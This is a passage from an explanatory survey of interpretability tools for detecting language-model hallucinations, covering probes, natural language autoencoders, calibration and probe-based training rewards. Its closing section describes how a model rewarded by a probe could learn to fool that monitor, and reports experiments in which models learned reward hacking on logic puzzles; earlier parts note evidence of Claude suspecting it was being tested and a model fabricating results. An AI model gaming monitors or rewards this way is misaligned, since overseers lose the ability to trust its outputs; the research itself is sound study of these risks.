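The probe's knowledge may come from its training labels rather than from the model. A probe trained on labelled birthplaces, for example, could learn which kinds of surname go with which towns. Testing it on facts that weren't in its training data, as Gekhman and colleagues did, rules out memorised answers as the explanation, but not learned rules like this one. Researchers can test for such rules with a classifier given only the text of the question and answer. They can also fine-tune the model on the same labels, as Liu and colleagues did. If the model's outputs then match the probe's, at least part of the original gap came from the difference in training.

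A probe's signal may come from the question. A baseline that uses only features of the prompt tests for this, and ranking several answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Gekhman and colleagues point out a related problem, that a probe may detect that an answer is wrong without any sign of the right one. Ranking helps here too, because a K of 1 requires the score to place the right answers above every wrong candidate. The triage and abstention probes only had to classify the prompt, so they most needed a text baseline, but neither study reports one.

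The model may not use the state at all. Testing this requires an intervention, and of these five studies only the triage one included any. Its failed interventions don't settle the question. The direction that worked best had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction separating hazards from benign cases, so the researchers mostly tested something other than the probe's own signal. A better test would push the hidden state along the probe's direction on new cases and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time for the random comparison at their highest strength, but at half that strength their direction clearly did better than a random one.

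Even if a study passed all three tests, saying that the model "knows" the answer could mislead. Gekhman's probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed both the question and a candidate answer. The state that marks "Volvo Buses" as correct doesn't exist until someone puts "Volvo Buses" in the prompt. When the model has only the question, its hidden states may not contain that name. This would explain how an answer could rank first but never appear in 1,000 attempts. People, too, sometimes recognise a name in a list when they couldn't think of it themselves. Gekhman's evidence supports the claim that models recognise some answers they can't recall, which is weaker than the claim that they know an answer and withhold it.

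### Using the readings anyway

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on models' internals can still guide useful action. It counts a finding as actionable if it leads people to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. For example, a user who sees a sign of uncertainty could check the answer, or an engineer could send the question to a stronger model, without changing a hidden state. The paper cites a system that matched GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost by routing questions according to uncertainty, although uncertainty can also be measured without hidden states. Another of its examples is Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of Claude.

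They also say researchers should show that a method beats ordinary alternatives such as better prompts and fine-tuning, works on other models and leaves unrelated abilities intact. They acknowledge that many lines of research don't have this evidence yet, and that in one benchmark prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than interpretability methods did.

Basu and colleagues suggest running the triage probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for a person to review. The monitor could be useful whether or not the model uses the information or can be said to know it in a stronger sense, as long as the flags are accurate on new patients. It would also have to beat a simple classifier that reads the patient's message, because a hospital could run that classifier without access to the model's hidden states.

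## Checking descriptions of internal states in words

A probe tests for one thing the researcher chose in advance, such as whether a patient's message describes a hazard. A researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for could use a tool that describes the whole hidden state. A sparse autoencoder describes it as a list of directions, and a verbaliser describes it in sentences. Either description could be wrong, and nobody can check it by looking at the state, because the state is a list of numbers. Researchers therefore often test whether they can rebuild the state from its description.

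### Reconstruction as a test

If h is a hidden state and ĥ is the version rebuilt from its description, the usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average hidden state, ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between h and ĥ, and E means the average over many states. A perfect copy scores 1, and a method that ignores the description and always returns the average state scores 0.

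Suppose a model has four hidden states: (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The first number marks whether a statement is about cities or arithmetic, and the second marks whether it is true. The average is (0, 0), and each state's squared distance from it is 10² + 1² = 101. If the descriptions record only the topic, the rebuilt states are (10, 0) and (−10, 0). The squared error for each original state is then 1, so the FVE is 1 − 1/101, or about 0.99. If the descriptions record only whether the statement is true, the squared error is 100 and the FVE is about 0.01.

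Someone looking for hallucinations would much prefer the descriptions that score 0.01. A high FVE means a description preserves whatever makes the states differ most, which may be unrelated to truth.

### Stable features

A list of features can also rebuild every state and still be hard to interpret. A model's own neuron values, for example, reproduce the state exactly. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second score, stability, which measures whether the features can be told apart.

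Some methods treat each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a long list. Suppose the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The state (1, 1) could be the sum of the first two features or about 1.41 times the third, so we can't tell from the state alone whether it contains two concepts or one.

This happens when features point in similar directions. Let K be the largest number of features that any state uses, and let μ be the greatest similarity between two features. Hu and colleagues prove that the features remain distinguishable if

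μ < 1/(2K − 1)

With K = 2, the similarity must be below 0.33, but in the example it is 0.71. Few real lists meet this condition for every feature and state, so the stability score is the highest quantile of the similarities and feature counts at which the condition still holds. Like FVE, the score has a maximum of 1.

Hu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons reconstructed the models' internal states well but had low stability. Features from two public collections of sparse autoencoders, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, were more stable but reconstructed the states less accurately. On Wikipedia text, the larger Gemma Scope autoencoders had an average fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.71 and a stability of 0.89 for Gemma 2 9B, compared with an FVE of 0.76 and a stability of 0.67 for Gemma 2 2B.

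The researchers' own autoencoder activates a feature only when its signal passes a learned threshold. It scored at least 0.95 and 0.98 on every language model they tried. Some of this improvement probably comes from training on the kind of text used in the test. When the researchers trained an existing design themselves, it scored 0.93 and 0.98 for Gemma 2 9B, far above Gemma Scope.

More stable features also tended to have clearer meanings. But stability is a property of the directions, not of the names that a person or another model gives them. A stable feature can still have a misleading name, just as the "known name" features described earlier hardly affected refusals at natural values.

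### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's internal state in English, which avoids the naming step. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for three Claude models.

Each NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt for a description, in which the hidden state replaces one token's vector, and writes a few short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the state came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map turns its last hidden state into ĥ.

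An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a state from a middle layer as if it were a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a "warm start", in which Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and wrote down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the hidden states, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This training gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

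The researchers then trained the two copies together. They used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that gave a small reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learned to rebuild states from the verbaliser's latest descriptions. A penalty kept the wording close to the style of the warm start. The final NLAs had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The finished NLAs don't seem to use a private code, since paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

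To test whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, then added the difference between the two rebuilt states to the real state at a chosen strength. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Replacing the real state with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on the model's rhyme.

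This edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so it might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push. But the tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

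### Confabulation

A confabulation is an unsupported claim in a description of a model's internal state. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, gives an example from the carrot couplet, where the NLA's description included the false claim that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that such claims are common and that their rate stays roughly flat during training, but don't state the rate in the text. They found that claims about a passage's general theme are more often right than claims about its details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA got the subject right but named a source the passage didn't mention. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading NLAs for themes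 and checking any important conclusion by another method.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the text that the target model had processed. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. In one case, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave it as Kristopher Ellis.

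These figures probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the hidden state, because a state can contain information that isn't in the text yet. When the NLA correctly described Opus 4.6 as about to rhyme with "rabbit", the word had not yet appeared in the poem, so a judge who saw only the text could have marked the claim as unsupported. This is less likely to explain the invented names.

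Claims about the text are easy to check, but the verbaliser's description of Mythos 5.1's invented game results, mentioned at the start, is harder to verify. The description was supposed to reveal whether the model's hidden state represented the results as fabricated, and the transcript shows only that they were fabricated. The verbaliser is a capable language model and could have worked out for itself that such a passage was suspicious.

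Activation oracles, which answer a researcher's questions about a hidden state, have the same weakness. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers are often too vague to be proved wrong, and that they confidently hallucinate when pressed for specifics. Some apparent successes come from recovering and paraphrasing the words near the chosen token. A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian can guess "yes", whereas an NLA would have to bring up the subject unprompted.

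### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test for a description of an internal state. A description that identifies the state is enough to rebuild it, even if it doesn't explain what the state does.

A description of an internal state might list words that activate it, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also claim that the model is choosing to soften bad news. Suppose the description is scored by how closely the state's vector can be rebuilt from it. The list alone might be enough to rebuild the vector, in which case deleting the claim wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt vector. An intervention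 on the state could test the claim, because it should change the output differently if the model is softening bad news than if it is estimating social class.

A true description can identify an internal state without explaining it. When a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first explains why the model is representing Texas. A reconstructor that recovered only "Texas" from each description would give them the same score.

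When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting a true claim usually increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that a claim close to the text's content can help reconstruction even if it is false. If a passage is about Warsaw, the false claim that it mentions Kraków still helps the reconstructor find the states for Polish cities.

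The argument is convincing as a criticism of FVE, but it doesn't show that NLA descriptions are mostly false. The bad-news example assumes that the explanatory part adds nothing to the reconstruction, but Šekrst and Geld accept that such words sometimes change the rebuilt state. If a hidden state encodes a plan to soften bad news, mentioning the plan may well help to rebuild that state. Finding out how often this happens would take experiments.

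*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how a released natural language autoencoder (NLA) based on Qwen2.5-7B describes hidden states. Denamganaï turned descriptions back into hidden states and checked which rebuilt state was closest to the real one. The NLA's own description gave a closer match than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When Denamganaï changed one claim in each description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", the original gave the closer match only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this result isn't clearly different from guessing.

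This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, but the test has a serious weakness. Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original description was true, but Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was invented, the test compared two false claims, and even a reconstructor sensitive to the truth should give a result near 50%. The test also used only 35 altered descriptions, which changed claims about the conversation but none about the model's processing.

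Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed much the same method, makes a similar point about his own results in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. He generated descriptions of 1,000 hidden states and rebuilt each state from its description. In 95.7% of cases, the rebuilt state was closer to its original than to any other real state. Chalnev cautions that this mostly confirms that the two halves of the system work together, not that the descriptions are good. A unique serial number for each state would score even higher on this test. He also advises researchers who already know their question to train a linear probe instead, because the short text loses much of the information in the state.

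*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested four released NLAs on vectors made by arithmetic, such as the state for "king" minus the state for "man" plus the state for "woman". When the states were taken at the words themselves, the descriptions named the expected word ("queen" in this case) 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The NLAs hadn't been trained on such combinations, so their descriptions must reflect some of the structure of the hidden states. But the test only checks whether an NLA can identify the concept in a vector, not whether it is right about what the model is doing with that concept.

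Whether these descriptions are accurate matters most when there is no other way to check. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions contained signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld reply that the results would be the same if the internal state tracked only artificial wording or the benchmark's format, and Claude had no belief about being tested.

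The percentages also depend on how the researchers counted transcripts. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any one token suggested awareness of a test. If one description in 200 did so by chance, 22% of transcripts would count. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the results, because the rate for ordinary conversations was low, but the 26% figure doesn't measure the share of problems on which the model believed it was in a test.

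### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues argue that a description can be useful, well supported or well written without being all three, so they score each property separately. To measure usefulness, they give a judge model only the description and ask it to answer questions about the original text, pick the text's true continuation from ten options, or predict whether the target model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification. A second judge checks the description's claims against the text, and a third counts writing faults, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences.

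The judge could answer some of these questions from a vague description that gave only the topic. The researchers therefore also used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge who lent the book. After the warm start, the judge typically gave the right answer two to three times as much probability with the matching description as with the other text's description. A few hundred training steps raised this ratio to between three and eleven.

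The descriptions were therefore becoming more useful. But in the three models that Lek and colleagues trained, the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing faults also rose. In contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in the Claude models. The two teams used different models and judges, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

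Part of the problem may be what the standard reward leaves out. Suppose a hidden state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly states that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities. But the two that remain, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), still average to zero. For vectors of length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the states that fit the description. With or without the word "horizontal", μ is (0, 0) and the error is 2, so the verbaliser gets no reward for this information.

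Flow-NLA changes the reconstructor's task. It receives the description together with a noisy copy of the state,

x = ah + bε

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the true state is (1, 0), a is 0.8, b is 0.6, and the noise turns the state into (0.5, 0.5). This point is equally close to "right" and "up", so the reconstructor can't tell which is correct. A description of the state as horizontal rules out "up", and "left" is much further away. The description now reduces the error and earns a reward. In training, Flow-NLA adds up such errors over many levels of noise.

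The table compares Flow-NLA with Anthropic's released NLAs and with the researchers' own versions of the standard method. "Accuracy" is the share of questions about the text that the judge answers correctly.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing faults per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released NLA | 79.4% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard, retrained | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
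| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released NLA | 84.7% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard, retrained | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard, retrained | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful and contained fewer unsupported claims, mostly because the method prevented the share of such claims from rising during training. That share was already high after the warm start and stayed near or below that level, and most claims were still unsupported at the end.

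It isn't obvious why the new reward helps. The four-direction example explains how Flow-NLA can reward more information, but the reward doesn't compare claims with the text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it could still favour unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger used to look for words such as "false", turns a hidden state into a ranked list of words without using a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the method, which ranks each word by how much the hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later in the text.

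A Jacobian is a table of small effects. Here it records how much each number in the model's final hidden state changes when one number in an earlier state changes slightly. The researchers compute

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t]

where h_t is the state at token t in the chosen layer, h_final,t′ is the last layer's state at the same token or a later one, and E is the average over positions and 1,000 prompts. They multiply a hidden state by J, then apply the model's usual final step, which gives every token a score.

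For example, suppose on average each unit of a hidden state's first number raises the score of "Poland" by 3 and "ship" by 1, and each unit of its second number lowers "Poland" by 1 and raises "ship" by 2. Without the model's rescaling, the state (2, 1) gives "Poland" a score of 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and "ship" a score of 2 × 1 + 2 = 4, so "Poland" ranks higher.

Averaging over many prompts is meant to find words that the state generally makes the model more likely to use, even if it doesn't use them this time. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens ranked "halfway" and "done" highly as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

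The lens can't invent a white jacket the way an NLA can, because it only multiplies the state by a fixed table and applies the final step. It can still mislead, since an average over 1,000 prompts may not match what the state does in the current one. A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. If "false" and "Kraków" both rank highly, the model might be representing Kraków as the wrong answer, or some other claim about Kraków as false.

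The words' directions also account for only a small part of what the model represents. The researchers found that with that part suppressed, the model could still write fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning. In roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few they mainly show the next token. The basic lens has directions only for single-token words. "Berdychiv" takes several tokens, so a model could represent Conrad's real birthplace without the name appearing in the list.

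## Turning a probe score into a decision about an answer

Someone who runs a language model for the public must decide whether to show each answer, check it or withhold it. A probe gives each answer a score, and the operator has to choose how high that score must be before acting.

### Thresholds and base rates

A detector flags every answer whose score reaches a threshold. Its recall is the share of hallucinations it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of correct answers it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations.

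Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all answers that are hallucinations. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives the formula:

precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate. Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and checks 10,000 answers. The last column of the table gives the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high.

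| Base rate | Hallucinations flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,200 of 4,000 | 600 of 6,000 | 84% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 47% | 0.59 |
| 2% | 160 of 200 | 980 of 9,800 | 14% | 0.24 |

The detector is equally good at telling hallucinations from correct answers in all three rows. But about five in six of the answers it flags are hallucinations in the first row, and only one in seven in the last. As models hallucinate less, the same detector produces more false alarms for each hallucination it catches.

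*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect by applying one detector to three sets of data. Its precision was 100% and 91% on the first two, where most or all of the items were of the kind it was meant to detect. On the third, its precision was only 18%, because just 10.5% of the items were of that kind. The formula had predicted 17.7%.

The formula works only if recall and the false positive rate stay the same, and they may not. For example, training a model to refuse can leave it with a larger share of associated hallucinations, so recall could fall along with the base rate.

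The threshold should also be set without looking at the test data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* sets it so that the detector flags 80% of the known attacks in its training data. Another approach is to compare costs. If an answer has a probability p of being a hallucination, flagging it is worthwhile when

p × (cost of a missed hallucination) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless check)

If missing a hallucination is nine times as bad as checking an answer needlessly, the threshold for checking should be 0.1. This works only if the detector's scores are accurate probabilities.

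### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the actual hallucination rates, so that about 80% of the answers scoring near 0.8 are hallucinations. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups with similar scores, find the gap between each group's average score and its hallucination rate, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If every answer scores either 0.2 or 0.8, and the hallucination rates in those two groups are 30% and 70%, both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is also 0.1.

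A well-calibrated detector can still fail to distinguish hallucinations from correct answers. If 10% of answers are hallucinations, a detector that gives every answer a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any two answers apart. In *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of detection methods, the best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.083 but an AUROC of only 0.527, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Another method ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.638, but its ECE was 0.372. Among answers it scored between 0.05 and 0.20, 39% to 69% were hallucinations.

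Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a probe is perfectly calibrated on data where 35% of answers are hallucinations. The odds that a typical answer is a hallucination are 0.54 to 1, and a score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1, so this score multiplies the odds by 1.86. On data where only 9.3% of answers are hallucinations, the odds start at 0.10 to 1 and the same score raises them to 0.19 to 1, a probability of 16%. A developer who knows the new base rate can correct the scores this way if nothing else has changed.

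### Semantic entropy

The main alternative to a probe is to ask the model the same question several times. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. "Berdychiv" and "He was born in Berdychiv" have the same meaning, so they are counted together. If we ask a model ten times where Joseph Conrad was born, and seven answers mean Berdychiv, two mean Kraków and one means Kyiv, the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. If all ten mean Kraków, the entropy is zero and the method misses the error.

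Measuring semantic entropy also takes a lot of computation. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, put it at five to ten times the computation needed to generate a single answer. A linear probe on the model's hidden states adds almost none, because the model has already computed those states. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues combined the two ideas by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from one answer, which took less computation than sampling but was less accurate.

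Semantic entropy needs no labelled hallucinations, except perhaps a few to set the threshold. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors and their benchmarks, observes that training on more labels often makes a detector more accurate on similar data but harder to use with other models and subjects.

### Invented names in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, only some of which are false. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to score every token as the model writes it. It focuses on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because their boundaries are usually clear.

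To label the training data, Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each entity in the models' answers. An entity counted as a hallucination if Claude found it unsupported or couldn't find enough information. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinations. A probe evaluated against these labels could therefore be marked wrong for a correct prediction or marked right for repeating one of Claude's mistakes.

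Each entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with recall at a 10% false positive rate in brackets. The last column is for probes trained together with adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
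| Long medical answers | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| Trivia | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| Mathematics | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

The probes had a large lead on long answers, but on short ones their lead depended on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the uncertainty of the next-token distribution detected wrong trivia answers slightly better than the linear probe did (0.94 against 0.92).

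The probes' training data contained no mathematics, so the last row suggests that they detect more than invented names. But mathematical solutions don't contain such entities, so the researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. A longer solution has more chances to contain a high score, and harder problems probably need longer solutions. Comparing the probe with a baseline that used only solution length would show how much length affects the result.

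Probes trained only on trivia had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. When tested on trivia, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on trivia.

Even the best probe would make many mistakes. Suppose an answer contains 60 entities, six of them invented. At a false positive rate of 10%, the probe with adapters would flag about four of the invented entities and five of the real ones. Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop Llama 3.3 70B from answering short factual questions when any token's score was too high. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe made the remaining answers more accurate, but meaningfully reducing hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers don't consider the method reliable enough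 for practical use.

The probes may also miss false connections between real things. Joseph Conrad and Kraków both exist, so an answer that wrongly gives Kraków as his birthplace contains no invented entity.

### Reading another model's answer

Unlike semantic entropy, the probes above need the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, which developers of closed models don't usually provide. An observer model avoids this problem. It processes the finished answer without generating any text, and a probe uses the observer's hidden states to score the answer.

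O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A Single Direction of Truth*, using Gemma 2 models as observers. The observer read a source text followed by a sentence that either agreed with it or didn't. On two sets of news articles, the probe had F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99. On ContraTales, a set of short stories whose last sentence may contradict what came before (for example, a bald character goes for a haircut), it scored 0.75, or up to 0.84 with the largest observer.

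These scores may be hard to reproduce on ordinary errors, because language models wrote the false sentences on request. On the news articles, even a check for words that didn't appear in the source scored within about 15 points of the probe. The ContraTales score is also less impressive than it looks, because flagging every ending would give an F1 of 0.67 if half of the endings are contradictory.

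Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on more realistic data, using 15,090 human-labelled responses from six models in RAGTruth. An observer model with between 3 and 14 billion weights read each response, and the probe used the observer's hidden states from a middle layer, averaged over all the response's tokens. The AUROC on new responses was 0.879 with the smallest observer and 0.894 with the largest. Reading one response took 60 to 198 milliseconds on average, while sampling several answers takes seconds.

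When asked directly whether a response contained anything unsupported, the same observers achieved AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728. These results come from a single prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

The probe was fairly well calibrated on the test data as a whole, where 34.9% of the responses contained hallucinations. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.073 and 0.088, depending on the observer, but was as high as 0.121 within single tasks. With the largest observer and a threshold of 0.5, the F1 score was 0.763 overall but only about 0.40 on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which hallucinated about 10% of the time. An F1 of 0.40 could mean that the probe catches 70% of the hallucinations with a precision of 28%. The low base rate explains part of the drop, but the probe was also somewhat worse at ranking these two models' responses, with AUROCs of 0.81 and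 0.82. Choosing a new threshold for each model would help with the low base rate but would not improve the ranking.

### Whose knowledge the probe detects

An observer model can detect an unsupported claim that it didn't write, so the signal in its hidden states can't be information that only the writer had about the claim being false. When the source is in the prompt, any model that can interpret both the source and the claim could detect that they disagree.

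The same explanation could apply to a probe on the writer's own hidden states. After writing a sentence, a model processes that sentence as part of its input, so its later hidden states may reflect what any reader could notice. To test whether a model has inside information about its own errors, a researcher would need to compare a probe on its hidden states with a probe on those of an equally capable observer. A higher score for the first probe would be evidence of inside information.

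Rathmayr and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but Obeso and colleagues made a similar one. They used each of five models as an observer, probing its hidden states as it read answers written by the other four. The AUROCs typically differed by only 0.02 to 0.04 from those of probes on the writer's own hidden states. Probes on larger models did better whichever model had written the answer. These results suggest that most of the signal is available to any reader with enough knowledge, though larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain part of their advantage.

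In practice, an observer model could be useful because it might catch errors that the writer model's own hidden states don't reveal. If the writer's weights link Conrad to Kraków but the observer's link him to Berdychiv, the observer's weights contain information that the writer's lack. But the observer would also miss the error if both models had learned the same wrong association, which seems likely when they have trained on similar text.

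### Rewarding a model with a probe's score

A developer can also use a probe's scores to train the model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to teach Gemma 3 12B to correct its own hallucinations, in five steps:

1. One probe finds the entities in the model's answer, and another estimates the probability that each is a hallucination.
2. When that probability is high enough, the model receives a separate prompt asking whether it wants to keep, retract or correct the claim.
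3. The model writes a retraction or correction if it chooses to make one.
4. Another probe scores the result. There is one such probe for retractions and one for corrections.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward also depends on whether the text is readable and on topic.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, had labelled the examples used to train the probes. Using it to score the responses during training would have cost an estimated $344,064 for the first 300 steps. The probes cost about $3,818.

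The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of this doesn't come from the trained model writing more accurately by itself. Out of every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, the full system removes 58:

| Source of the reduction | Hallucinations removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors without help | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
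| Corrections and retractions fix the flagged errors themselves | 13 |

The largest part of the effect comes from admissions of error in the text. Once an answer contains one, the model hallucinates less as it continues. It also makes slightly fewer claims (59 instead of 64 on average), but that drop is too small to explain most of the effect. The full system also generates 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and uses the probes to choose one.

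Training accounts for only part of the headline reduction. With the same monitoring and its corrections placed in the text, the original model did about as well as the trained model did when its corrections were kept outside the answer, which was a 31% reduction. The monitoring probes also missed many errors, with a precision of 85% and a recall of 56% at a threshold of 0.7. The system mishandled 42% of the errors they caught, according to Gemini, which graded both the training examples and the final results. The researchers checked many of Gemini's judgements by hand, but any consistent mistakes it makes could still affect both the training and the score.

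### Whether a trained model escapes its probe

A model rewarded for high probe scores might learn to raise them without becoming more accurate. It could change its hidden states so that the probe scores false claims like true ones, or write text that the probe scores too highly.

Prasad and colleagues prevent the first problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which processes the trained model's text. Training can change the trained model's hidden states but not the copy's. The trained model could still learn to write text that misleads the probes. Gemini's grades for the corrections also improved during training, which suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale. The researchers warn that further training might change this.

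How developers use the score in training also affects whether the probe stays reliable. If they let the training algorithm calculate how each change to the weights would affect the probe's output, it can adjust the hidden states directly to get a better score from the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports that Fel and colleagues found a probe stayed largely reliable when its score served only as a reward, without such a calculation.

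Training can affect a probe even if nobody uses the probe's score. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model with 3 billion weights on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded the model for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. In some runs, the model learned to give this answer to at least 80% of the puzzles for which "derivable" was wrong.

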